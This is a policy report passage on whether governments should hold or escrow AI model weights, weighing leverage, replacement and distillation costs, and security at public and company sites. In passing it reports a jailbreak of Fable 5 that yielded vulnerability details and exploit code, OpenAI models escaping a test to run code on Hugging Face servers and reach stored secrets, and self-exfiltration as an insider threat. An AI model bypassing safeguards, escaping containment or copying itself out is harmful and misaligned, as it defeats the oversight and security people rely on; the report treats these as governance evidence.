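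During each call, the Clipper chip sent a block of data from which investigators holding the chip's key could recover the key to that conversation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to defeat this system. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try false blocks until one passed, and then talk securely without leaving investigators a usable key. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

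Officials continued to promote other forms of key escrow. In 1997 Hal Abelson and ten other cryptographers and security specialists argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that any such system creates a route to secret data that the data's owner does not control. Insiders could abuse it, and a store of many people's keys would attract thieves. They worried most about scale. The proposed systems would have had to serve millions of users and thousands of police agencies, in secret and at short notice, and nobody knew how to build that securely.

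A weight escrow involves one developer and a handful of key-holders, who know one another and can take days to check a request, so most of the objections about scale don't apply. Releases are open, so the developer can object. Abelson and colleagues also recognised that businesses have good reasons to keep spare keys for their own stored data, and a deposited model is more like stored data than a tapped phone call.

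The objection about theft applies more strongly to weight escrow than to key escrow, because a single deposit could be worth $100 million or more. Blaze's attack showed that Clipper's users could pass the official check without supplying anything useful. A developer could do the same by depositing a different model from the one it sells.

### Depositing microbes under the Budapest Treaty

Patent law offers a more successful precedent. An inventor must normally describe an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, but a written description is often not enough to reproduce a newly isolated bacterium. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, the inventor can deposit a sample with one of about 50 recognised culture collections, and every member country must accept that deposit for its own patent procedure.

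The treaty's rules address several problems a weight escrow would face. The collection tests whether the organism is alive when it arrives and at reasonable intervals afterwards. It must keep the sample for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for it. If the sample dies, the depositor has three months after being notified to supply a new one, with a signed statement that it is the same organism. A patent office can certify that an outsider is entitled to a sample, so the collection does not have to work that out itself.

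A government could borrow that last rule by naming a public body to certify that a release trigger has occurred, so the escrow agent would not have to wait for an arbitrator. The developer would want that body to be independent of the ministry receiving the weights. The treaty is less helpful for checking that the deposit is the right one, because it requires a test that the organism is alive but not proof that it matches the patent. Similarly, loading a model shows only that it runs.

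Depositors accept these rules because they want a patent, and they keep their own cultures and can go on using them. Under weight escrow, the developer also keeps its own copy of the weights and can go on using it. In the contested release above, the ministry can test the new version properly and publish what it finds. To stop the developer from selling that version, the ministry would need a court order or a regulator with power over the developer's service.

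## Does holding the weights preserve leverage over the developer?

Exclusive custody, unlike escrow, lets a government withhold the model from a developer that breaks the agreement. This leverage is greatest when the model is new and, on plausible assumptions, falls by three-quarters within a year. If the developer has hidden even one copy, the government loses nearly all of this leverage immediately.

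### What a threat to withhold is worth

The case for custody as a source of leverage depends on three premises:

- The developer needs this particular model.
- It cannot replace the model cheaply.
- It believes that the government would really withhold the model.

Suppose the developer of the example model has promised to serve public hospitals at cost, and the government threatens to cut it off if it stops. The developer can keep the promise, walk away from the model and lose the profit it still expected, or pay for a replacement and carry on. It will keep the promise only if that is the cheapest choice. The most the government can extract at any time is therefore the smaller of the model's remaining profit and the cost of replacing it:

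*L*(*t*) ≤ min(*V*(*t*), *R*(*t*))

Here *L* is the leverage after *t* years, *V* is the remaining profit from the model, including anything it would contribute to later models, and *R* is the replacement cost.

For the example model, assume that replacement costs $100 million on the day training ends and that this cost falls threefold a year, so *R* = 100 × 3⁻ᵗ. Assume also that the developer expects $60 million of profit and that the remaining profit halves every six months, so *V* = 60 × 4⁻ᵗ. In millions of dollars:

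| Time since training ended | Remaining profit | Replacement cost | Most the threat can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 6 months | 30 | 58 | 30 |
| 1 year | 15 | 33 | 15 |
| 18 months | 7.5 | 19 | 7.5 |
| 2 years | 3.8 | 11 | 3.8 |

With these figures, the remaining profit is always less than the cost of a replacement, so it alone limits the government's leverage. If the model were more profitable, any profit above the replacement cost would add no leverage. A developer that expected $400 million of profit would pay $100 million for a replacement rather than lose that profit, so the threat would be no stronger than if it expected $100 million.

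Retraining the model also takes time. If the developer began a new 104-day training run on the first day, it would lose about $20 million in profit on top of the $100 million for computing. A small company might not be able to raise the money, in which case only the remaining profit would limit the government's leverage.

The bound assumes the developer is certain that the government would act. If the developer sees only a one-in-four chance of that, the threat is worth roughly a quarter as much, and a promise that costs $5 million to keep would hold for about nine months instead of 21.

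### How quickly a model loses its value

Developers rarely publish the profit from a single model, so the evidence for the six-month assumption is indirect. One sign is how quickly companies release models better than their own. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and was selling a better model, Fable 5.1, by 1 September, 84 days later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the models on an index that combines many tests. Fable 5 scored at least 323, Fable 5.1 was the first closed model on public sale to reach 337, and Fable 5.2 led in early December with 368. Competitors were just as quick. *AI software progress*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, uses a different index and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1 by mid-September.

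Prices are another sign. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year, which means it halves every four to five months. A developer that sells an unchanged model has to cut its price or lose customers to newer models. Profit may fall more slowly than price because the model also becomes cheaper to run, so it seems reasonable to guess that profit halves every six months.

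The newest models earn a premium. The newsletter Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most capable closed model even though open ones keep improving. A government that holds only last year's model cannot withhold the one that earns this premium.

Some models become outdated more slowly. Foresight, which was trained on English health records, has no obvious competitor because nobody else can get the records. A government has more leverage over the developer of such a model, but most of that leverage comes from controlling the data, which the government could do without keeping the weights.

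### Substitutes that anyone can download

A developer that loses access to its model can start again from one that someone else has published. How much this helps depends on how far published models trail the best closed ones. Raschka measures the gap by taking an open model's score and finding the day a closed model on public sale first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and the gap grows each day until the next open release.

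Other measurements mostly fall between four and ten months:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of four months since January 2026 on general ability, but six to seven months on cybersecurity.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
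- *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret.

The secret tests are probably more accurate, since developers can train their models to do well on questions they have seen. A downloadable substitute is therefore likely to be somewhat worse in practice than its scores on public tests suggest. Some of a developer's customers may also refuse to use a Chinese model, which would leave the developer with the slower American releases.

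The government's leverage drops abruptly when a good substitute appears. Suppose one appears four months after training ends, when the example model has about $38 million of profit left and would cost $69 million to retrain. If the developer can adapt the substitute for an assumed $5 million, the government's threat is worth $5 million from that day on. The remaining profit also falls, because competitors can download the substitute and sell it.

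These gaps are measured from the best closed models. A model trained on a limited public budget may be no better than the best open models when it is finished, in which case an open substitute already exists.

### The cost of training it again

Training a model of a given ability is getting cheaper because better methods and data reduce the amount of computing required, and each dollar buys more computing. A threefold yearly fall in replacement cost is a cautious assumption.

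*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the first trend, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold and a likely range of twofold to fiftyfold. It calls the evidence shoddy because companies seldom disclose how much computing they used and the tests go out of date. Published estimates for the first stage of training alone range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a forum post, argues that the computing needed to match what others have already achieved falls very quickly. A commenter thought the post's figures were too high but that threefold was too low.

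On the second trend, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If methods and data also improve tenfold a year, the replacement cost would fall almost fifteenfold a year. If they improve only twofold, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would still fall about threefold.

The developer also has less to redo than the $100 million suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use more computing on experiments than on final training runs. The developer of the example model keeps the results of its experiments, so it has to repeat only the final run.

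For the largest companies, even the full price would be minor. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. The price would matter more to a start-up such as Sarvam, whose entire computing subsidy from the Indian government was about $11 million. Demand for AI chips also still exceeds supply, so even a small company with enough money might have to wait for them.

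### Copying the model through its own answers

Public hosting gives the developer a cheaper way to replace the model: distillation, or training another model on the hosted one's answers.

Companies already appear to train models on competitors' answers on a large scale. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Anthropic is a competitor, but the amounts involved are plausible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Researchers needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, into smaller models.

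The results of distillation depend heavily on the size of the new model. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition called AIME. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. From these and other cases, Epoch AI concludes with little confidence that distillation can cut the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several times over, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do better on popular tests than on real work. They also tend to need further training by trial and error, which the developer has to do itself.

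A national service that gives 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day produces 10 billion tokens a day, or 4 billion in less than ten hours. If the developer of the example model sells 1% of those answers, it can collect 4 billion tokens in 40 days by saving what its customers receive. It would not have to send any unusual requests, so the government would see nothing suspicious.

The government can forbid distillation in the contract, but it could detect a breach only by examining the developer's later models. It could also limit how many answers the developer may buy, but a limit low enough to prevent distillation would also prevent most sales, and so reduce the profit that makes the developer want the model.

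The effect of these changes on the original estimate is large. Each row below alters one assumption about the example model, and the figures are again the most the threat can extract, in millions of dollars:

| Changed assumption | At once | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 15 | 3.8 |
| Profit halves every year, not every six months | 60 | 42 | 30 | 11 |
| Replacement cost falls fifteenfold a year | 60 | 26 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
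| Distillation cuts the replacement cost to a fifth | 20 | 12 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| The developer has a hidden copy | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The rows for faster progress and distillation partly overlap, because some of the measured progress comes from training on other models' answers. Combining them in full would count that progress twice.

### If the developer has a copy

If the developer keeps a hidden copy of the weights, the cost of replacing the model falls from $100 million to the price of a hard drive. The developer still has to rent chips to run the model, but it would have paid for those anyway. A hidden copy of an earlier checkpoint would work nearly as well.

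A hidden copy is harder to use than a legitimate one. If a developer offered an identical service right after losing its model, it would reveal that it had kept a copy. To avoid this, it would have to train the copy a little further and sell it as a new model, or use it only inside the company. If it expected a 20% chance of being caught and a $50 million fine, using the copy would cost it $10 million on average, and the government would have up to $10 million of leverage. But that leverage comes from the fine, which the government could write into an ordinary contract without keeping any weights.

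The government cannot prove that nobody copied the weights, so it cannot tell which row of the table applies. It may believe it has $30 million of leverage when it has none, and would find out only when the developer ignored the threat.

### Would the government carry out the threat?

Switching off a widely used model hurts its users as well as its developer. If public hospitals rely on the example model to write up patients' notes, switching it off to punish the developer for a breach would also disrupt the work of the government's own doctors. If hardly anyone uses the model, the government can switch it off without complaint, but the developer has little to lose. NHS England could pause Foresight easily because it was a research project with no paying customers.

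A government can avoid part of this problem by penalizing the developer while keeping the service running. It could stop the developer's sales to new customers, refuse its further training jobs or withhold its share of the income. At the profit assumed for the example model, losing the first month's income would cost the developer about $6.5 million, and the hospitals' service would not change. This penalty is smaller than a shutdown, but it is a better threat because the developer would expect the government to impose it.

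Keeping the service running requires engineers who can restart the model when it fails, maintain the safety filters and adapt the software when the chips change. If only the developer's staff can do this, the developer can counter a government threat by threatening to withdraw them, which would leave the government with weights it could not reliably use. Before making any threat, the government would need its own operators who had already practised running the model without the developer's help.

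Even a well-run service becomes outdated if the developer stops supplying new versions. The Pentagon had a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, but it still worried about depending on Anthropic for later versions. A government that breaks with a developer gives up the developer's next model, and the developer knows this when it judges whether a threat to break is serious.

Governments sometimes accept such costs. The Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude, and in June 2026 another US department made Anthropic withdraw two models from the public, even though the government did not hold the weights of either.

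### How the United States stopped Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems.

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report. An official told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

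Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company added in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

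On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government had wanted the shutdown all along and used export law because it had no direct power to ban the model.

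This was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein. The government used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once, without public consultation. It was unclear whether the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user abroad receives only answers and never sees the weights, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has exported the model. The government might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but the regulations do not normally treat merely potential access to a technology as an export. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P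 Global, 2026).

The government relaxed the order before any court ruled on it. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

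Anthropic made several concessions while the models were suspended. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing for joint research. It also agreed to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this extended work it was already doing with the government.

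The episode fits the three premises well. Anthropic needed Fable 5, because it lost the model for almost 19 of the 84 days before a better version replaced it. It could not quickly substitute another because its next model was not ready. It had no reason to doubt the threat once the government had carried it out. The company had refused an informal request but complied with a binding order within hours. Bove adds that Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, was also under pressure because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might not want a company whose products the government could turn off.

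The government could not have kept the suspension in place indefinitely either. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, and Axios reported that the suspension had weakened allies' cyber defences. These harms fell on the country that gave the order, and they would have been the same if the weights had been on a government computer.

Custody of the weights would have let officials shut the models down without relying on Anthropic to obey or on a doubtful reading of export law. That would matter most with a developer that ignored orders or was outside the government's jurisdiction. But even if officials had kept Fable 5 switched off indefinitely, they would still have needed Anthropic to make the changes they wanted, such as the new filter, which came from the company's engineers.

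Legal power also has little effect on models that anyone can download. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests, Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and the order did nothing to stop people from using Kimi. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such models had already made restricting Mythos pointless.

American lawmakers have since looked for a more regular way to stop a model, also without taking the weights. In July, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked a start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order leading developers to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to an opinion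 article in CyberScoop. A developer would still operate the switch, so the government would again depend on the developer to comply.

### When the government owned the nuclear fuel

The United States government once owned the nuclear fuel that private companies used. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all the country's enriched uranium and plutonium. A 1954 act allowed companies to build and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel. Companies leased it, paid an annual charge based on its value, and paid for whatever they used up or lost. The government also owned the plutonium that formed in their reactors and paid them for it.

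A company could earn money from nuclear fuel without owning it, and the commission could take the fuel back if the company broke the rules. A similar arrangement for AI seems promising, but model weights lack some of the physical properties of nuclear fuel.

Inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring how much a plant holds. A fuel plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 180 should have 520 left. If inspectors find only 510, they know that 10 kilograms are missing. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for about 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Investigators never fully agreed on whether it had been lost in processing or someone had taken it, but the shortfall gave them a reason to investigate. The same method can't reveal that someone has copied model weights, because a supercomputer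 that held two terabytes before the copying still holds two terabytes afterwards.

Fuel was also very hard to replace. The commission ran the country's only enrichment plants, which were enormous, so a company that lost its fuel could not buy more from anyone else in the country. By contrast, a developer that loses its model can rent chips from a cloud company or download a substitute.

Most importantly for leverage, reactors use up their fuel. The operator had to return to the commission for more every year or two, and the commission could then ask whether the operator had kept to its terms. A model does not wear out with use, so a developer with a copy only has to come back to train a better model.

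Congress ended compulsory government ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964 and phased out the leasing of fuel for power reactors by 1973. The government kept control of the industry without owning the fuel, because companies still needed a licence to hold it and still depended on the government's enrichment plants for new deliveries.

The next allocation of computing is the closest AI equivalent to the next delivery of fuel. *Trends in AI* finds that the cost of training the most advanced models rises 3.5-fold a year, so a developer that spent $100 million on one model would need about $350 million a year later to keep pace. A government that had offered $100 million of that could threaten to withdraw the offer. Holding the example model's weights would by then give it at most $15 million of leverage, even if no other copy existed. A government could also divide a large award into stages, as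 IndiaAI does, but that gives it no leverage after the last stage, or over a developer that can easily pay for its own computing.

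## Would the weights be safer in government hands?

A classified laboratory would probably protect a model's weights from theft better than a leading AI company does, but an ordinary academic supercomputer would probably be less secure than either. The officials who hold the weights could also misuse the model, and a more secure building would not prevent that.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight theft use a scale from RAND (2024). Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with specialists from government, security firms and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each one should stop:

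| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and a second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a log of all sensitive activity |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
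| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, except those in use for a service; eight layers |

Level 4 security is meant to withstand operations that a leading state can mount more than 100 times a year, and Level 5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the state cares about most. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* compares one of these top-priority operations to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged that Level 5 was not yet possible and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

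The upper levels are rough guides. RAND's specialists largely agreed on Levels 1 and 2, but some thought the Level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Where developers and governments stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are at about Level 3. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below that level, according to a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 recounted in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same assessments as placing both below Level 3. Either way, the companies can stop many criminals but cannot rely on stopping skilled hackers who work for a state.

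Developers' plans will not close the security gap soon. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's current security standard covers attacks by criminals, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover a state that develops a new attack specifically to steal the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to enable developers to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years.

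Governments do not publish comparable ratings for their own computing centres, so any comparison has to start with how they work. RAND's Level 5 requires protection equal to the US rules for Top Secret information. On the classified network at Los Alamos, where OpenAI's o3 runs, the staff hold security clearances and the machines have no connection to the internet. Those rules cover much of RAND's list, although they were not designed for model weights. A classified laboratory would therefore probably rate higher than today's AI companies.

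Academic supercomputers are built for sharing. Researchers at many universities log in over the internet and run their own code, and some have accounts at several centres. Most programmes that give developers public computing use these machines. Unless a government provided a separate secure site, the weights would be less secure in its custody than on a leading developer's own systems.

### Breaches at public institutions

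In May 2020 attackers broke into academic supercomputers across Europe. Operators took about a dozen machines offline in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, including ARCHER, Britain's national research supercomputer in Edinburgh, and five systems in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which later trained Apertus, cut off outside access.

The attackers logged in with credentials stolen from real users. Because researchers had accounts at several centres, the attackers could move from one to the next. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, which links research computing centres, found that one group had used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. A thief who wanted a valuable model could have tried to get in the same way. A second proof of identity at login, which RAND expects even at Level 1, would have made the stolen credentials much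 less useful.

In July 2025, attackers used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to enter several hundred organisations around the world. Microsoft linked the attacks to three groups based in China. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US nuclear weapons programme and oversees Los Alamos. The Department of Energy said very few systems were affected, and officials knew of no loss of classified information. The weights of o3 were on a separate, classified network, a protection that weights kept on a government's office systems would not have had.

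Isolation does not stop insiders from stealing files. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the Central Intelligence Agency, copied many of the agency's secret hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them the following March. According to the agency's own review, the loss was between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The higher figure is 17 times the size of the example model. The agency might never have noticed the theft, according to the review, if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state and nobody had published them.

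The records collected for security clearances can themselves be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people, most of whom had been through background checks for government work. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to find employees with debts or secrets and put pressure on them. In testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) mentions this theft alongside the theft of data on about half of all Americans from the credit agency Equifax.

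### Breaches at AI companies

AI companies have had frequent breaches too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.
- In March 2026 Anthropic revealed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model through a badly configured website system, and later that month exposed the source code of its programming tool.
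- In April 2026 unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic began its limited release.

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. These reports describe exposed code, leaked information and unauthorised use, but no stolen weights.

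RAND counts one leak, and arguably two, of weights from models that were among the best of their time. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from copies that the developers had given to someone else, which is a bad sign for any arrangement that gives a copy to an outside party.

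Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the AI infrastructure company Fireworks had two breaches in October 2026. In the second, attackers came through an outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines and took datasets and billing records. Custody in India or South Korea would carry the same risk, because private companies run the public computing there.

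Sometimes the security threat comes from the model itself. When OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026, they ran code on 41 servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets, such as passwords, in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A public computing centre that tested such a model would face the same problem. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* classifies a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leaves specific defences to a later version.

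Securing the weights does not protect a model from distillation if the public can use it, whoever runs it. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six firms based in China had distilled American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### One copy or two

Whether government storage raises or lowers the risk of theft depends heavily on whether the developer keeps its copy. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site, and the sites are independent. If the developer keeps a readable copy and an escrow agent holds another, the chance that thieves fail at both sites is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the annual chance of a theft is 9.75%. If the government moves the only copy to its own site, the chance stays at 5%.

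The government's site may be safer or less safe than the developer's. In the table, the developer's risk stays at 5%, while the other site's risk is 1% (perhaps a classified laboratory), 5%, or 15% (perhaps an open academic machine). These figures are assumptions. Each cell gives the yearly chance that thieves get a usable copy from somewhere:

| Arrangement | Other site at 1% | Other site at 5% | Other site at 15% |
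|---|---|---|---|
| Developer holds the only copy | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Readable copy at both sites | 5.95% | 9.75% | 19.25% |
| Only copy moves to the other site | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Developer's copy plus an encrypted deposit with a split key | 5.00% | 5.01% | 5.02% |

A second readable copy always adds risk, however secure its site is. The increase is smaller if both sites share a weakness, such as the same faulty software, because thieves who can break into one can then often break into the other. Exclusive government custody reduces the risk only if the government's site is safer than the developer's and the developer has given up its copy. If the developer secretly kept the weights on an office drive, there would still be two copies, and the hidden one would probably be less well protected.

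Encryption removes most of the extra risk from escrow. With the five key-holders described earlier, any three of whom can open the deposit, a thief needs the encrypted file and three shares of the key. If each share has an independent 5% risk, the chance of getting at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Multiplying that by the 5% risk for the file gives a risk of about 0.006% for the deposit. This figure depends heavily on the key-holders being independent. If they all keep their shares on the same kind of device and there is a 5% chance that one flaw exposes every share, the risk for the deposit rises to 0.25% and the total to 5.24%, still far below 9.75%.

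The agent can also keep the deposit offline, on an encrypted drive in a vault, so that nobody can reach it over a network. Malware can still reach offline computers, as the Stuxnet worm did at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably on USB drives. The agent also has to decrypt each new version to check that it runs, which creates a readable copy for a day or so. Checking it on an isolated machine and wiping the machine afterwards would limit the danger.

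Offline storage works much better for escrow than for exclusive custody with public hosting. An escrow deposit can stay in a vault for years because nobody needs it until a release. A hosted model has to be in the memory of machines that answer outside requests, so the government must defend a working service around the clock.

Risk also builds up over time. At a 5% annual risk of theft, a single site has about a 23% chance of at least one theft within five years, and two readable copies have about a 40% chance. An escrow agent can limit this risk by destroying old versions that wouldn't be needed to restore a service. If a government stored ten developers' models in one building, one break-in could expose all ten, and a foreign state would have much more reason to attempt it.

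### The case for state protection

A good argument for giving the state a bigger role is that a company at Level 3 cannot be expected to defeat a foreign intelligence service by itself, and the damage from a stolen model could extend well beyond the company. Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the result widely. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) adds that a theft could seriously weaken a government's ability to respond to a dangerous model, and therefore recommends that the state ensure protection is in place before such models exist.

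States also have tools that companies lack. They can collect intelligence on planned attacks and investigate an employee's background far more deeply. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls its own vetting scheme the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but leaves open whether any private scheme can be good enough.

Several recent proposals would make the security of AI developers a public responsibility. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should stop treating developers' security as a private business decision. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level defined in a RAND report that Nevo led. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would treat AI somewhat like nuclear material. Federal agencies would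 define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, and independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. OpenAI also wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

A government could provide much of this protection without taking the weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals and compared four options for AI. Mandatory standards, backed by inspections and government-run test attacks, offered the most security but placed the heaviest burden on companies. Conditions on federal contracts would burden companies less but bind only developers that wanted government business. Industry certification and voluntary cooperation would probably achieve less. All four options leave the model with its developer, so none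 creates a second copy to guard.

For leading developers, government help with security looks better than government custody. The government's specialists could improve security at the site where the weights already are, and the developer's engineers could continue working on the weights there. A small start-up, by contrast, may have no security team. Its weights could be safer in a well-guarded section of a public computing centre than on rented machines, if the only copy stayed there.

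### If officials misuse the model

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Officials could use it to read millions of private messages, pick out critics of the government or prepare cyberattacks on political opponents. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse such requests. Once it has handed over a copy, it may not know about them, as with the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

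Public hosting also creates a temptation to read what people ask the model, because whoever runs a service may be able to see those requests. A doctor might describe a patient, or a journalist might paste in a leaked document. Confidential computing can hide requests from the operator, but the government would have to choose to install it and let outsiders verify it.

Democratic states with written rules have misused surveillance systems before. In a ruling published in 2023, a US court found that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had improperly searched a database of foreign intelligence more than 278,000 times over several years. The searches covered people arrested during protests in 2020 and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. An AI model would make such abuses easier, since it could read the results as well as find them.

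This worry counts less against custody when good open models are available. A government determined to spy on its citizens can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, remove its safeguards and run it on its own machines without permission. Custody of a better model gives the government only the capabilities that open models lack. Those could matter in cybersecurity, where open models are further behind, but make little difference in sorting through messages, which older models already do well.

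### What the proposed checks achieve

An independent custodian would stop a minister from simply ordering ministry staff to run the model. Its independence depends on who funds it and who can appoint and dismiss its leaders. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit US government agencies. Eight of them sued, and a judge later ruled that their dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate them. If the executive could dismiss a custodian's leaders in the same way, the custodian would offer little protection when it was most needed.

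Logs can reveal misuse after it happens. Auditors found the FBI's improper searches because the system had logged them, though many had gone on for a long time. RAND's Level 4 calls for hardware that protects the logs themselves, which would make it harder for an administrator to delete an embarrassing entry. Someone outside the government's control must also read the logs. Even then, they would not cover what an official did with a copy on another computer.

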